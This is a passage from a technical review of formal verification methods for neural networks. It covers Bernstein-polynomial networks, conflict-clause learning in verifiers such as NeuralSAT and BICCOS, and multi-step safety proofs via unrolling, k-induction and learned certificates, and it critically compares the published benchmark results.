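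To bound a whole network, the method works forwards from the range of the inputs:

1. Use interval arithmetic to pass the current ranges through a layer's weights.
2. For each neuron, calculate the Bernstein coefficients on the resulting range.
3. Take the smallest and largest coefficients as the range of the neuron's output, and continue with the next layer.

Training also needs these ranges, because each polynomial is defined only on a bounded interval. Khedr and Shoukry update them at every training step, which adds between 0.2 and 5 times the normal training time. Checking a property of the whole input domain then takes almost no further computation, since the ranges are already stored.

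The first step is the weak point because it still treats the neurons as independent. Bernstein coefficients tighten the bounds on each activation but do not remove the error this causes. Certified training can reduce that error by penalising loose bounds, so that the network learns weights that give tighter intervals.

Khedr and Shoukry trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, using polynomials of degree 2 to 6, and tried to prove that small changes to an image could not change its class. Their method, which uses the Bernstein form, certified a high proportion of the images. Interval propagation certified none of the networks as robust, and its bounds became exponentially looser as the degree rose. These results show that the Bernstein form bounds polynomial networks better than interval propagation does, but not that polynomial networks are easier to verify than ReLU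 networks, because both methods were tested on the same polynomial networks. In their 2023 preprint, Khedr and Shoukry claim that certified training made the polynomial networks as robust as the best ReLU networks and "in many cases" more so. In the version published in 2024, they claim only comparable results.

Bernstein polynomials can also bound an ordinary ReLU network without retraining. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) reports tighter bounds in less time than alpha-CROWN, a bound propagation method. But its polynomials use all of the network's inputs at once, so the number of coefficients in a dense representation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some of the comparisons in *Formal Verification of AI-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Polynomial Approximations* (Fatnassi, 2024) use random networks with two to four inputs and two layers of 20 neurons.

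### Millions of parameters in a few seconds

Shoukry claims in a 2024 poster to verify networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds, but does not specify the networks, the property or the accuracy. The claim matches the DeepBern-Nets results, and later work cites those results when repeating it. If the claim rests on them, the networks are image classifiers, the property is that small changes to one image don't alter its class, and the method is incomplete. The claim would then not cover closed-loop systems. The size alone is not remarkable, since α,β-CROWN has proved or disproved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

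Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, report tightness on a harder problem, finding all the inputs in a box that lead to a target set of outputs. BernBRS splits the box and the neurons' ranges into cases, and certifies some cases as meeting the target and others as missing it. In the tests, the box surrounded an image, and about half of the box met the target. The table shows the share of that half that BernBRS certified, averaged over three images, for two networks of each size.

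| Images | Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Network 1: certified | Seconds | Network 2: certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 × 100 | 114,000 | 63% | 16 | 70% | 19 |
| Digits | 4 × 500 | 1.2 million | 48% | 73 | 14% | 63 |
| Road signs | 4 × 100 | 346,000 | 43% | 16 | 16% | 20 |
| Road signs | 4 × 500 | 2.3 million | 37% | 137 | 6% | 126 |
| Photographs | 4 × 100 | 343,000 | 65% | 15 | 25% | 14 |
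| Photographs | 4 × 500 | 2.3 million | 48% | 137 | 2% | 88 |

An adapted CROWN-based method certified nothing in the same time, so BernBRS is a clear improvement for these networks. But its results get less precise as the networks get wider, and for the last network it also ruled out almost none of the inputs that miss the target. A method can therefore quickly compute sound bounds for millions of parameters that are too loose to be very informative.

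The lowest test accuracies were 96.6 per cent for digits, 88.9 for road signs and 48.2 for photographs. The last figure is poor, since ordinary convolutional networks exceed 90 per cent on the same photographs. Some of the gap must come from using fully connected networks, but determining how much comes from the activation or the training would require comparison with a ReLU network of the same design.

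### What the polynomials can express

Bernstein activations don't seem to limit what a network can learn. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din et al., 2026) argues that with L layers of degree-n polynomials, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with depth, in proportion to n^(−L) for sufficiently smooth functions. The proof makes the strong assumption that the network can represent the best polynomial of degree n^L. With five layers, degree 3 and two inputs, that polynomial has 29,890 coefficients, and a small network can't set them all independently.

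Albool and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. On a particle physics dataset, a Bernstein network with 72,578 parameters outperformed a ReLU network with 9.8 million. This comparison exaggerates the saving, however, because most of the ReLU network's 150 layers contributed little. Tripling its size from 3.2 million parameters barely improved its score. Albool and colleagues also picked the smallest winning Bernstein network from 240 trained models, but used the best of only three runs for each ReLU architecture. For the smallest architecture, the Bernstein network needed about 20 per cent more parameters than the ReLU one.

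None of this measures how easy the networks are to verify. A network that fits data well may still have loose bounds, and training it for tight bounds may reduce its accuracy.

### Polynomial constraints in the solver

If the controller and the physics are both polynomial, a solver limited to convex constraints cannot handle the loop exactly. *PolyARBerNN* presents a solver for polynomial inequalities over bounded variables. Such inequalities are decidable, unlike nonlinear constraints in general, but complete algorithms for them are slow. The solver therefore uses convex polynomials as abstractions to resolve as much of the search space as it can, then calls a complete solver on the rest.

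The disc that SMC could not exclude exactly shows how this works. A point is outside the unit disc, or on its edge, if

p = 1 − x1² − x2² ≤ 0.

When x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, simple algebra gives

1 − x1 − x2 ≤ p ≤ 1.5 − x1 − x2.

Both outer expressions are linear and therefore convex. The upper one proves that a point satisfies the constraint if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, and the lower one proves that it doesn't if x1 + x2 is below 1. Only the strip in between, three-eighths of the square, is ambiguous, and the solver can divide it further or pass it on.

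This gives no information about a region where the upper function is always positive and the lower one always negative. PolyARBerNN therefore also uses Bernstein coefficients to discard regions. A small neural network chooses which abstraction to try next. Every abstraction is valid, so a bad choice wastes time but can't make the answer wrong.

*PolyARBerNN* reports a speedup of 100 times over Z3, Yices and PVS on standard tests. Fatnassi describes two applications, designing a controller for an oscillator and computing reachable sets of polynomial systems, but neither involves verifying a neural network controller. Such a network would be a demanding input. Substituting one layer into the next multiplies the degrees, so three layers of degree 4 give a polynomial of degree 64. Keeping the layers separate avoids this but adds variables for every neuron.

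### Retraining the controller

Engineers rarely build controllers this way, however. The ACAS Xu prototype uses ReLUs, and most verification tools are designed for them, so switching to polynomials means giving up many of those tools. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a new bounding method because existing branch-and-bound algorithms for ReLU networks did not carry over easily. Albool and Shoukry left two leading methods out of their comparison because both are formulated for ReLU networks.

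Engineers can retrain the controller or distil it, which means training a new network, the student, to imitate the old one. Albool and Shoukry distilled the last block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The student, a Bernstein network, agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test sentences. They then allowed one word to vary in each of 43 sentences and used BernBRS to prove that 6,320 of 6,321 candidate words left the student's answer unchanged. The original model's answer stayed the same for all 6,321. Albool and Shoukry stress that this agreement is empirical and that the proofs cover only the student.

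A controller has an advantage here because the engineer can install the student in place of the original, so the proof applies to the network that runs. The student must still control the machine well enough. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. The runner fell in 8 of 50 runs. They report no ReLU controller trained in the same way, so how the new activation affects performance is unknown. They also replaced the simulator's physics with a linear approximation around recorded runs, and looked back at most 20 steps, or one second, from a fall. The certificates identify which starting states lead to a fall in that approximation, but guarantee nothing about the simulated robot itself.

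Recent work gives engineers more reasons to use these networks. *RampoNN* (2025) uses them to compute reachable sets while searching for vulnerabilities in physical systems. *Bern2Edge* (2026) uses them to compress larger networks for small devices, so engineers could put them in products for reasons unrelated to verification.

Engineers can also keep the ReLUs and change only the training. In the 2026 comparison of closed-loop tools, the navigation controller with robust training was much easier to verify than the one with standard training. Existing verification tools still work on such networks, so a new activation has to do better than a robustly trained ReLU network to be worth adopting. The published Bernstein experiments on control don't include that comparison.

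## Whether learning from conflicts pays for neural networks

A complete verifier for a ReLU controller has to search over the phases of the ReLUs. SMC turns every infeasible convex program into a conflict clause for the SAT solver. Ordinary branch and bound closes a refuted branch without recording anything from it, yet it overtook the SMT solvers on large networks. Clauses may therefore save little work once a verifier computes good bounds.

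### When a clause saves work

When a search fixes the phases of several neurons in turn and the bounds then rule out the branch, the simplest clause to learn forbids exactly that combination of phases. This clause is correct, but it prunes nothing that ordinary backtracking wouldn't already avoid without storing a clause. Every other branch split from the failed one at some neuron and has the opposite phase there, so it already satisfies the clause.

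Within one search tree, a clause saves work only if it omits at least one of the choices on the failed path. A clause that omits the split on neuron 7, for example, also applies where neuron 7 has the other phase, and can exclude combinations there that the search has not yet reached. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, observe this of constraints taken from refuted branches. They add that an unshortened constraint can still help in a different tree that makes the splits in another order.

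In the running example, assuming that neuron 1 is inactive forces neuron 2 to be inactive too and rules out the target of 1.5. The verifier then learns the clause "neuron 1 is active", which describes the branch the search would examine next anyway. The bounds rule out that branch as well, so the verifier solves three relaxed problems with or without learned clauses.

A clause can help if the search has made an irrelevant choice. Add a second state variable y between −1 and 1 and a third neuron h3 = max(0, y), and let

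x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 + 0.1h3.

The true maximum is now 1.1. Suppose the verifier splits first on neuron 3, which refutes neither phase, and then on neuron 1. Without learned clauses, it solves seven relaxed problems: the original, one for each phase of neuron 3, and one for each of the four combinations of phases of neurons 1 and 3. With learned clauses, it refutes both phases of neuron 1 while neuron 3 is active. Neither refutation depends on neuron 3, so the verifier learns the clauses "neuron 1 is active" and "neuron 1 is inactive". These contradict each other, so the search ends after four problems, without exploring the branch where neuron 3 is inactive.

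The real saving is smaller, because the verifier first has to determine that neuron 3 was irrelevant. If it does so by recalculating each of the two bounds without that split, the total rises to six. A GPU reduces the saving further, because it can handle the seven problems in three rounds of one, two and four, and the search with clauses also needs three rounds, or four with the extra calculations. A better branching rule would have started with neuron 1 and needed only three problems, so clauses only make up for a poor choice of split in this example.

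SMC depends much more on learned clauses, because its SAT solver proposes complete patterns, and a clause that includes every assignment in a pattern excludes only that pattern.

### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, present NeuralSAT, which combines SMC's basic idea with a much stronger theory solver. Its initial formula states only that each neuron is active or inactive. As in Sun and colleagues' formula for the LiDAR robot, every pattern satisfies it, so all further information has to come from the theory solver. The search has five parts:

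1. **Decide.** Choose a neuron and guess its phase. NeuralSAT picks the neuron by quickly estimating how much each candidate split would tighten the bounds on the output.
2. **Propagate.** If a clause can be satisfied only by one remaining neuron, fix that neuron's phase.
3. **Deduce.** Use a linear program to check whether the fixed phases are compatible, then pass bounds through the network. If the bounds exclude a violation, the branch fails. Otherwise, fix every neuron whose bounds show that its input cannot change sign.
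4. **Analyse the conflict.** Trace a failure back to the decisions behind it, learn a clause and return to an earlier decision, possibly skipping several levels.
5. **Restart.** After 300 branches or 50 seconds, drop all decisions but keep the clauses, and start again with a different order of splits.

An example from Duong and colleagues shows how the fourth part shortens a clause. The solver has made neuron 5 inactive in its third decision and neuron 1 active in its sixth. It already knows these clauses:

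- not 1, or 2
- not 2, or 4
- not 1, or 3, or 5
- not 3, or not 4

Here "2" means that neuron 2 is active. The solver infers from the state of neuron 1 that neurons 2 and 4 are active, and from the states of neurons 1 and 5 that neuron 3 is active. But neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active. Combining the clauses gives "not 1, or 5". This clause leaves out the first, second, fourth and fifth decisions, so it can exclude patterns elsewhere in the tree. The solver goes back to the third decision and immediately makes neuron 1 inactive.

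This analysis works when clauses contradict one another. When the bounds refute a branch, the solver must also identify which fixed phases the bounds depend on. Duong and colleagues don't explain how NeuralSAT does this. Their worked example shows a full run on a network with two hidden neurons. NeuralSAT first learns that one neuron must be active, then that the same neuron must be inactive. Each clause only restates the other branch, as in the running example.

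They also argue that clauses become more powerful as networks grow. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involves 16 neurons and can therefore exclude 2^62,448 patterns. But closing any branch with 16 fixed phases excludes just as many patterns without a clause. They would need to compare the length of the clauses with the length of the failed paths, but they report only the length of the clauses.

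### What the NeuralSAT and VeriStable tests measured

Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with three verifiers that use no clause learning (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum) and with two versions of Marabou. The problems covered ACAS Xu and several classifiers of digits and photographs. These are the totals, with the better of the two Marabou versions:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
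|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 452 | 133 |
| NeuralSAT | 411 | 136 |
| MN-BaB | 367 | 116 |
| nnenum | 228 | 78 |
| Marabou | 173 | 66 |

Nnenum and Marabou could not run on some of the larger networks. Duong and colleagues take NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou there as evidence for clause learning, but NeuralSAT also computes its bounds differently and can do so on a GPU. α,β-CROWN is a closer comparison because it uses similar bound propagation, and it proved more properties than NeuralSAT without clause learning. However, α,β-CROWN had been tuned for years, while NeuralSAT was a prototype.

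An ablation, which switches off one feature at a time, should separate these effects. Duong and colleagues ran one on 60 hard problems about photograph classifiers, after removing every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of the 60 with restarts and 38 without, while α,β-CROWN solved all 60. They present this as a test of clause learning and restarts, but both versions of NeuralSAT used clause learning, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect.

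Clauses may well account for some of those 20 problems. After a restart, the splits come in a different order, so even a clause that lists a whole failed path can exclude part of the new tree. But a new order can also help by itself if the first one was bad. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without clauses would help little, like rerunning a verifier with another random seed, but they did not test this.

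*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT into a tool called VeriStable. It mainly adds a stronger search for neurons whose phase is already determined. After fixing some phases, VeriStable takes up to 64 open neurons whose bounds lie closest to zero and tightens those bounds with a mixed-integer encoding of the network. If a neuron's input can no longer change sign, the solver fixes its phase without guessing. Planet does something similar with linear programs.

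VeriStable also processes up to 4,000 branches at once and has its own restart rule. The next table shows the effect of each addition on 51 hard problems about digit classifiers, with a 900-second limit per problem.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| with phase fixing | 6 | 833 |
| with parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
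| with parallel search and phase fixing | 38 | 431 |
| with all three | 48 | 330 |

Here too, every version uses clause learning. The rise from 4 to 38 comes from better bounds and parallel processing, and Duong and colleagues note that any verifier that splits on neurons could adopt both. Restarts add 3 problems without phase fixing and 10 with it. These gains could come from the learned clauses, the new order or both.

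VeriStable solved more of these problems than α,β-CROWN (40) and MN-BaB (20). However, the selection favoured VeriStable, because the team had removed all problems that either of the other two tools could solve within 200 seconds. Across all the benchmarks, VeriStable proved 440 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 432.

Parallel search also delays the use of learned clauses. VeriStable collects the clauses from a round only after it has processed every branch in that round, so with 4,000 branches in progress, a clause from one comes too late to help with the other 3,999.

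### Cuts from refuted branches

Zhou and colleagues brought learning from conflicts into α,β-CROWN itself. Their method, BICCOS, turns a refuted branch into a cutting plane instead of a clause. Let z_i be the variable from the mixed-integer encoding that is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the branch had fixed the neurons in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the cut is

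(sum of z_i over P) − (sum of z_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The refuted combination makes the left side equal to |P|, which violates the cut. Every other combination of phases makes it at least one smaller. The cut therefore has the same logical content as a clause. For instance, the clause "neuron 1 is active, or neuron 2 is inactive" becomes z2 − z1 ≤ 0.

Cuts have an advantage over clauses when the verifier relaxes the problem and lets z, the binary variable for whether a neuron is active, take fractional values. A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its neurons, whereas a cut can tighten the bounds before the search has split on any of them. Suppose two neurons have outputs h1 and h2 of at most 1 and cannot both be active. The relaxation already requires h1 ≤ z1 and h2 ≤ z2, so the cut z1 + z2 ≤ 1 limits h1 + h2 to 1. Bounding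 the neurons separately would allow the sum to reach 2.

A correct cut may also fail to tighten the bound. In the running example, the cut z2 ≤ z1 leaves the bound on x' at 5/3, because the relaxation can still reach that value at x = 1 with z1 = 1 and z2 = ⅓. The stronger cut h2 ≤ h1/2 relates the neurons' outputs and does not come from a refuted branch the way z2 ≤ z1 does.

To make its cuts useful in the current tree, BICCOS has to leave out some of the splits. It works as follows:

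1. Score each split on the failed path by how much it improved the bound.
2. Keep the splits with a positive multiplier in the bound calculation, and drop the lowest-scoring part of the rest.
3. Calculate the bound again with only the remaining splits.
4. If the bound still refutes the branch, add the shorter cut to all open branches.

The method also merges cuts where it can. From z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0 it derives z1 = 0, as a SAT solver would by combining the corresponding clauses. It searches the tree level by level because branches near the top have few splits and so produce cuts with few variables.

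Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same verifier, with the same branching rule and hardware. This is much closer to a direct test of learning from conflicts than the NeuralSAT experiments. The table shows some of their results. The upper limit is the share of images for which attacks found no counterexample, and the last two columns give the average number of branches on hard problems.

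| Images and network | Verified without cuts | With cuts from refuted branches | With cuts from a mixed-integer solver | Upper limit | Branches without cuts | Branches with cuts from refuted branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 3,331 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 1,566 | 26,609 |
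| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 65.0% | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 84.0% | 1,886 | 1,465 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 78.5% | 907 | 903 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The number of verified problems rose from 119 to 125 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Cuts from refuted branches increased the share of verified problems on all ten benchmarks in the full comparison, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

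The branch counts are harder to interpret. On the CNN-A-Adv photograph network, the cuts reduced the number of branches by more than two-thirds. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of branches rose 17-fold, probably because the version with cuts also solved some very hard problems, which were included in its average. On TinyImageNet, the number of branches hardly changed, but the average time fell from 29 to 14 seconds, so pruning alone cannot explain the improvement.

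Cuts can also come from a mixed-integer solver. On oval22, a benchmark of 30 problems, these cuts raised the number verified from 20 to 25, while cuts from refuted branches raised it only to 22. A version that chooses its features automatically reached 26. But the mixed-integer solver produced no cuts on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. Refuted branches can still provide cuts on these networks because the verifier has to process the branches anyway.

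BICCOS can also explore several shallow trees before the main search. Because the trees have different splits, even long cuts should be useful. In Zhou and colleagues' results, this step raised the verified share on two of the ten benchmarks and lowered it on four, although they say that it "significantly boosts performance".

### The cost of a short explanation

The multipliers in a verifier's bound don't reliably show which splits mattered. In the running example, when neuron 1 is active, the final step in bounding x' by 1 doesn't use the condition x ≥ 1, so its multiplier is zero. But without the split the bound returns to 5/3, because the split had replaced h1 with x − 1 and tightened the triangle of neuron 2. Zhou and colleagues warn that, in general, a zero multiplier does not prove a split irrelevant, which is why BICCOS recalculates the bound.

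That recalculation can take as much computation as processing another branch. BICCOS limits this by trying to shorten the cut only once per refuted branch, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search. It also drops many splits at once, so the resulting cut may still contain unnecessary ones, and if the attempt fails, BICCOS gets no shorter cut.

SMC's irreducible infeasible sets are more exact, but finding one requires solving a series of convex programs, each of which depends on the previous result, and this would leave most of a GPU idle. Even on a CPU, using these sets often saved no time overall in Shoukry and colleagues' sensor experiments.

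Recent work on Marabou obtains explanations from proofs instead. When a linear program has no solution, the solver can produce a weighted sum of its equations that contradicts the bounds on the variables. Only the bounds that appear in this sum matter. Each comes from the original problem, from a split, or from a lemma that the solver derived earlier from a ReLU and other bounds. In PICID, Isac and colleagues trace each lemma back through its proof until only original bounds and splits remain. These splits form the conflict clause.

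In the example with three neurons, the branch in which neuron 3 is active and neuron 1 is inactive leads to a contradiction. One proof uses x ≤ 1, which comes from the split on neuron 1, and h2 ≤ 0, a lemma that follows from x ≤ 1. It also uses h1 ≥ 0 and h3 ≤ 1, which hold in either phase. This proof does not use neuron 3's split, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is active" without recalculating any bound. Another proof could use h3 = y, which holds only when neuron 3 is active, and the clause would then include neuron 3 unnecessarily.

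PICID therefore tries to shorten the proof before deriving the clause, using a variant of an algorithm for removing unneeded lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) had suggested this use of shortened proofs, and noted that existing verifiers with clause learning did not derive clauses this way.

Isac and colleagues say that the resulting clauses speed up the search. They also report that PICID clearly outperforms an existing network verifier and an existing SMT solver that write proofs in the same format. The solvers differ in more than their clauses, so this comparison cannot show how much the clauses contribute. PICID relies on Marabou's linear programming methods, so its explanations take little computation only relative to the slower calculations it already performs for each branch.

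### Reusing conflicts across regions

Learning a clause is easier to justify if the verifier can reuse it in many queries. This matters for control, where engineers check the same network over many regions of the state space. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), reuse is sound if the new query refines the old one, meaning that both concern the same network and the new query's allowed inputs and outputs lie within those of the old one. A combination of phases that is impossible under the old query's conditions is also impossible under the new query's stricter ones, so the verifier can start the new query with all the old clauses.

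Sun and colleagues' pre-processing for the LiDAR robot meets this condition because every later check from a region only adds restrictions. The recorded conflicts sped up those checks far more than cuts sped up α,β-CROWN. But the SMC solver had no bounds on neurons whose phases were not yet fixed, so it relied on the clauses from those conflicts for nearly all its pruning.

Clauses learned in one region cannot be reused in a neighbouring one, because neither region contains the other. In the running example, "neuron 1 is inactive" holds for states between 0 and 0.9 but is false for states between 1.1 and 2. To share clauses, a verifier would have to analyse a larger region that contains both. This is awkward for the LiDAR robot, because the formula for its sensor readings changes from region to region. The larger query would have to allow every image that the robot could receive in any of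 the regions it covers, and looser conditions produce fewer conflicts.

Reuse is better suited to methods that divide a large set step by step, as many closed-loop tools do with the set of initial states. Each piece lies inside the set it came from, so that set's clauses remain valid for it. But the clauses help less as the pieces get smaller, because the bounds alone determine more of the phases. If a verifier cuts the running example at x = 1 and x = 2, the bounds determine both phases in each piece, and no inherited clause can help. Reuse should therefore be most valuable when a region is large enough to leave many phases open and the verifier has many queries to run on it.

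The condition also requires the network to stay the same. If engineers retrain the controller after a failed proof, its weights change and the old clauses may no longer be true, so the verifier has to learn clauses again.

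## Whether exact answers help over many time steps

A complete verifier can determine exactly what a controller does in one step, but a controller in use takes thousands of steps. One way to cover many steps is to encode the whole trajectory in a single formula for the solver. Another is to find a set of states that the system cannot leave in one step. Checking such a set takes only a one-step query, and the result holds for all later steps.

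### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling replaces the loop with K copies of the network and the physics. The first copy computes x(1) from x(0), the second computes x(2) from x(1), and so on. The solver then checks whether any of these states can be unsafe. If the physics is linear, the unrolled problem is still a monotone SMC formula, and Marabou or a mixed-integer solver could also decide it. No error builds up between steps, because the solver never replaces the reachable set with a simpler shape.

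The drawback is that a network with M neurons needs KM Boolean variables over K steps, which allows up to 2^(KM) patterns. Ten steps of the running example have 20 variables and about a million patterns. Almost none of these can occur, because after the first step x lies between 0 and 1, where both neurons output 0, but the solver still has to derive this from the formula. Some conflict clauses help at every step. For example, the clause "a, or not b" follows from the weights alone, so a solver that learns it for one step can copy it to the other nine.

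*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) unrolls control loops with nonlinear physics into mixed-integer programs. It encodes the ReLUs exactly and bounds each nonlinear function, such as a sine, between two piecewise linear ones. A proof therefore holds for the original discrete-time system, but a counterexample may exist only in the approximation. In the experiments, the bounds were accurate to within 2 per cent.

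The tool can either check directly whether the property can fail or compute reachable sets and compare them with the unsafe region. The table compares both modes with dReal, the SMT solver for nonlinear functions, and the reachability tool NNV.

| System | State variables | ReLUs | Steps | OVERT, direct query | OVERT, reachable sets | dReal | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 50 | 25 | 77 s | 99 s | no answer in 12 h | 483 s, not proved |
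| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 75 | 15 | 79 s | 232 s | 3.5 h | no answer in 12 h |
| The same cart, larger network | 4 | 300 | 15 | under 9 min | over 18 h | – | – |

Neither dReal nor NNV was built for this task, so Sidrane and colleagues had to write a wrapper for dReal and add discrete-time support to NNV. They also did not let NNV or OVERT split the initial set. The comparison between the two OVERT columns is fairer. Computing a reachable set means finding the exact minimum and maximum of every state variable, whereas the direct query only has to rule out one outcome. This made the direct query more than 100 times as fast on the larger cart network.

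OVERT can also stop after some steps, enclose the reachable states in a box and continue from there. For both pendulum controllers that Sidrane and colleagues tested, boxing the set after every step made it too large to prove the property. They proved it by computing tight sets over several steps at a time, at steps 10, 20 and 25. With the larger controller, this took just under 12 minutes instead of under 4. For a cruise-control system over 55 steps, the tighter sets improved the result only modestly, and the looser ones would have been enough. Exact reasoning across steps is therefore most useful when the loop would otherwise amplify the errors.

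### No algorithm settles every system for all time

Checking one step, then two, then three will eventually expose any violation, but for a safe system the checks never end. No algorithm can determine safety in every case. A piecewise affine system divides its state space into finitely many regions and follows a different affine rule in each. For such systems in general, it is undecidable whether a given starting state ever leads to a given region, because they can simulate any computer program and an algorithm for reachability would also determine whether any program halts.

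A linear plant with a ReLU controller is piecewise affine, but of a special kind, because the network's output is continuous. The result still applies, as a short construction shows. A program needs only two stacks of bits for its memory. Store a stack with bits b1, b2, … from the top down as the number

s = (2b1 + 1)/4 + (2b2 + 1)/4² + …

An empty stack gives 0, a stack with 0 on top gives a number from ¼ to ½, and a stack with 1 on top gives a number from ¾ to 1. Pushing a bit b changes s to s/4 + (2b + 1)/4, and popping it changes s to 4s − (2b + 1). Both rules are affine. A third state variable records which instruction comes next. Because the ranges have gaps between them, one can join the affine pieces into a continuous function. A ReLU network can represent any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces.

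The construction needs a plant in which the network can set every state variable, such as x' = x + u with as many inputs as states. It also needs unlimited time, no disturbances and exact real numbers, because it stores an arbitrarily long memory in the digits of s. The argument therefore doesn't cover controllers with finite precision. Bounding the state doesn't rule out the construction, because all its numbers are already bounded. The result applies to the whole class of systems, and particular ones can still be easy.

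### Sets that one step cannot leave

An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it enters. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. Checking that the system cannot leave the set involves one copy of the network, however long the system will run.

In the running example, one exact check shows that every state between 0 and 3 leads to a state between 0 and 1. The second interval lies inside the first, so the same check covers every later step, and no state after the start can reach 1.5. Interval arithmetic on the same starting states gives a range of −4 to 5, which doesn't prove safety because it includes unsafe states and extends beyond the states the check covered.

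But exactness matters only for the first step in this example. On the interval from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic shows that both neurons are inactive and x' = x, which proves the interval is invariant without any search. A loose method can therefore succeed if it is given the right set. Branch and bound could also compute the first step exactly after a single split, so a SAT solver isn't required.

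Finding an invariant set is the hard part. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general. Sun and colleagues' finite abstraction for the LiDAR robot finds one automatically, but only among sets made of whole cells.

### k-induction

The obvious candidate, the set of all safe states, often fails because some safe state, which the system may never visit, leads to an unsafe one. k-induction weakens the requirement. It checks that the first k states of every real trajectory are safe, and that no sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe state. These two conditions together prove safety for all time.

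Suppose the running example starts between 0 and 0.5 and the states from 0.9 to 1 are unsafe. With k = 1 the proof fails, because the safe state 1.05 leads to 0.95. With k = 2 it succeeds, because a counterexample would also need an earlier state that leads to 1.05 or another state above 1, and no state between 0 and 3 does.

Increasing k does not always make k-induction succeed. The system x' = 1.1x, started at 0, never moves, so it never reaches the unsafe states x ≥ 1. Yet for any k, starting from 1.1^(−k) gives k safe states followed by the unsafe state 1, so k-induction fails for every k. The invariant set {0} proves safety immediately.

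Amir and colleagues used Marabou for k-induction on Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 30 inputs and one layer of 48 ReLUs. They proved that Aurora eventually raises the sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, by showing that it cannot go two steps in a row without raising it. This proof took a few seconds, while the corresponding proof that Aurora eventually lowers the rate under poor conditions needed five steps and took about four and a half hours.

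*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* used a similar argument for a spacecraft. For each region of the state space, Marabou searched for a number of steps after which the spacecraft must have either moved closer to its target or slowed down. Speed cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the spacecraft must eventually start moving closer. Verifying the original controller, which had two layers of 256 neurons, was slow, and in many regions the property failed for every number of steps tried. The team therefore trained a new controller with two layers of 20 ReLUs, using a reward for approaching the target directly.

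Marabou then proved the property in all 71 regions. The longest sequence had 12 steps, and the median time per region was under 2 seconds, though the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest. The result does not prove that the spacecraft arrives, since it could approach and then drift away. Ruling that out would require proving a second property, which the team left for later work.

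### Certificates as solver queries

A safety certificate describes an invariant set indirectly, through a function V that assigns a number to each state. The spacecraft team used certificates that prove two things together, that the system reaches a goal and that it avoids unsafe states on the way. For constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, where x' is the state after x, the conditions are:

- V(x) ≥ γ at every state;
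- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is outside the goal, then V(x') ≤ V(x) − ε.

The value starts at β or below and keeps falling until the system reaches the goal, so it never rises to α and the system never enters an unsafe state. The value also cannot fall below γ, so the system reaches the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps. A barrier function proves only safety. It must satisfy the second and third conditions, and the weaker requirement that V(x) ≤ β implies V(x') ≤ β.

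A solver checks a condition by searching for a state that violates it. The query for the last condition contains the controller once and V twice, for x and x'. If V is a network with M neurons, like the controller, the query has 3M neurons, compared with KM for unrolling K steps.

The usual way to find V is to learn it:

1. Train a network V, and often the controller with it, on sampled states. The training penalises any sample that violates a condition or satisfies it by too small a margin.
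2. Ask the solver for a state that violates a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If there is none, the certificate is proved.

Suppose the running example starts between 2 and 2.5, with the states from 0.9 to 1 unsafe as before. The system jumps to a state between 0 and 0.5 and stays there. V must therefore be low on both intervals and high on the unsafe states between them. Let β = 0 and α = 0.4, and suppose that training produces

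V(x) = max(0, min(x − 0.5, 2 − x)).

This function is 0 up to x = 0.5, positive from there to x = 2, and 0 again afterwards. The solver reports x = 2.95, where V is 0. The next state is 0.95, where V is 0.45, so the barrier condition fails. After retraining, V might be

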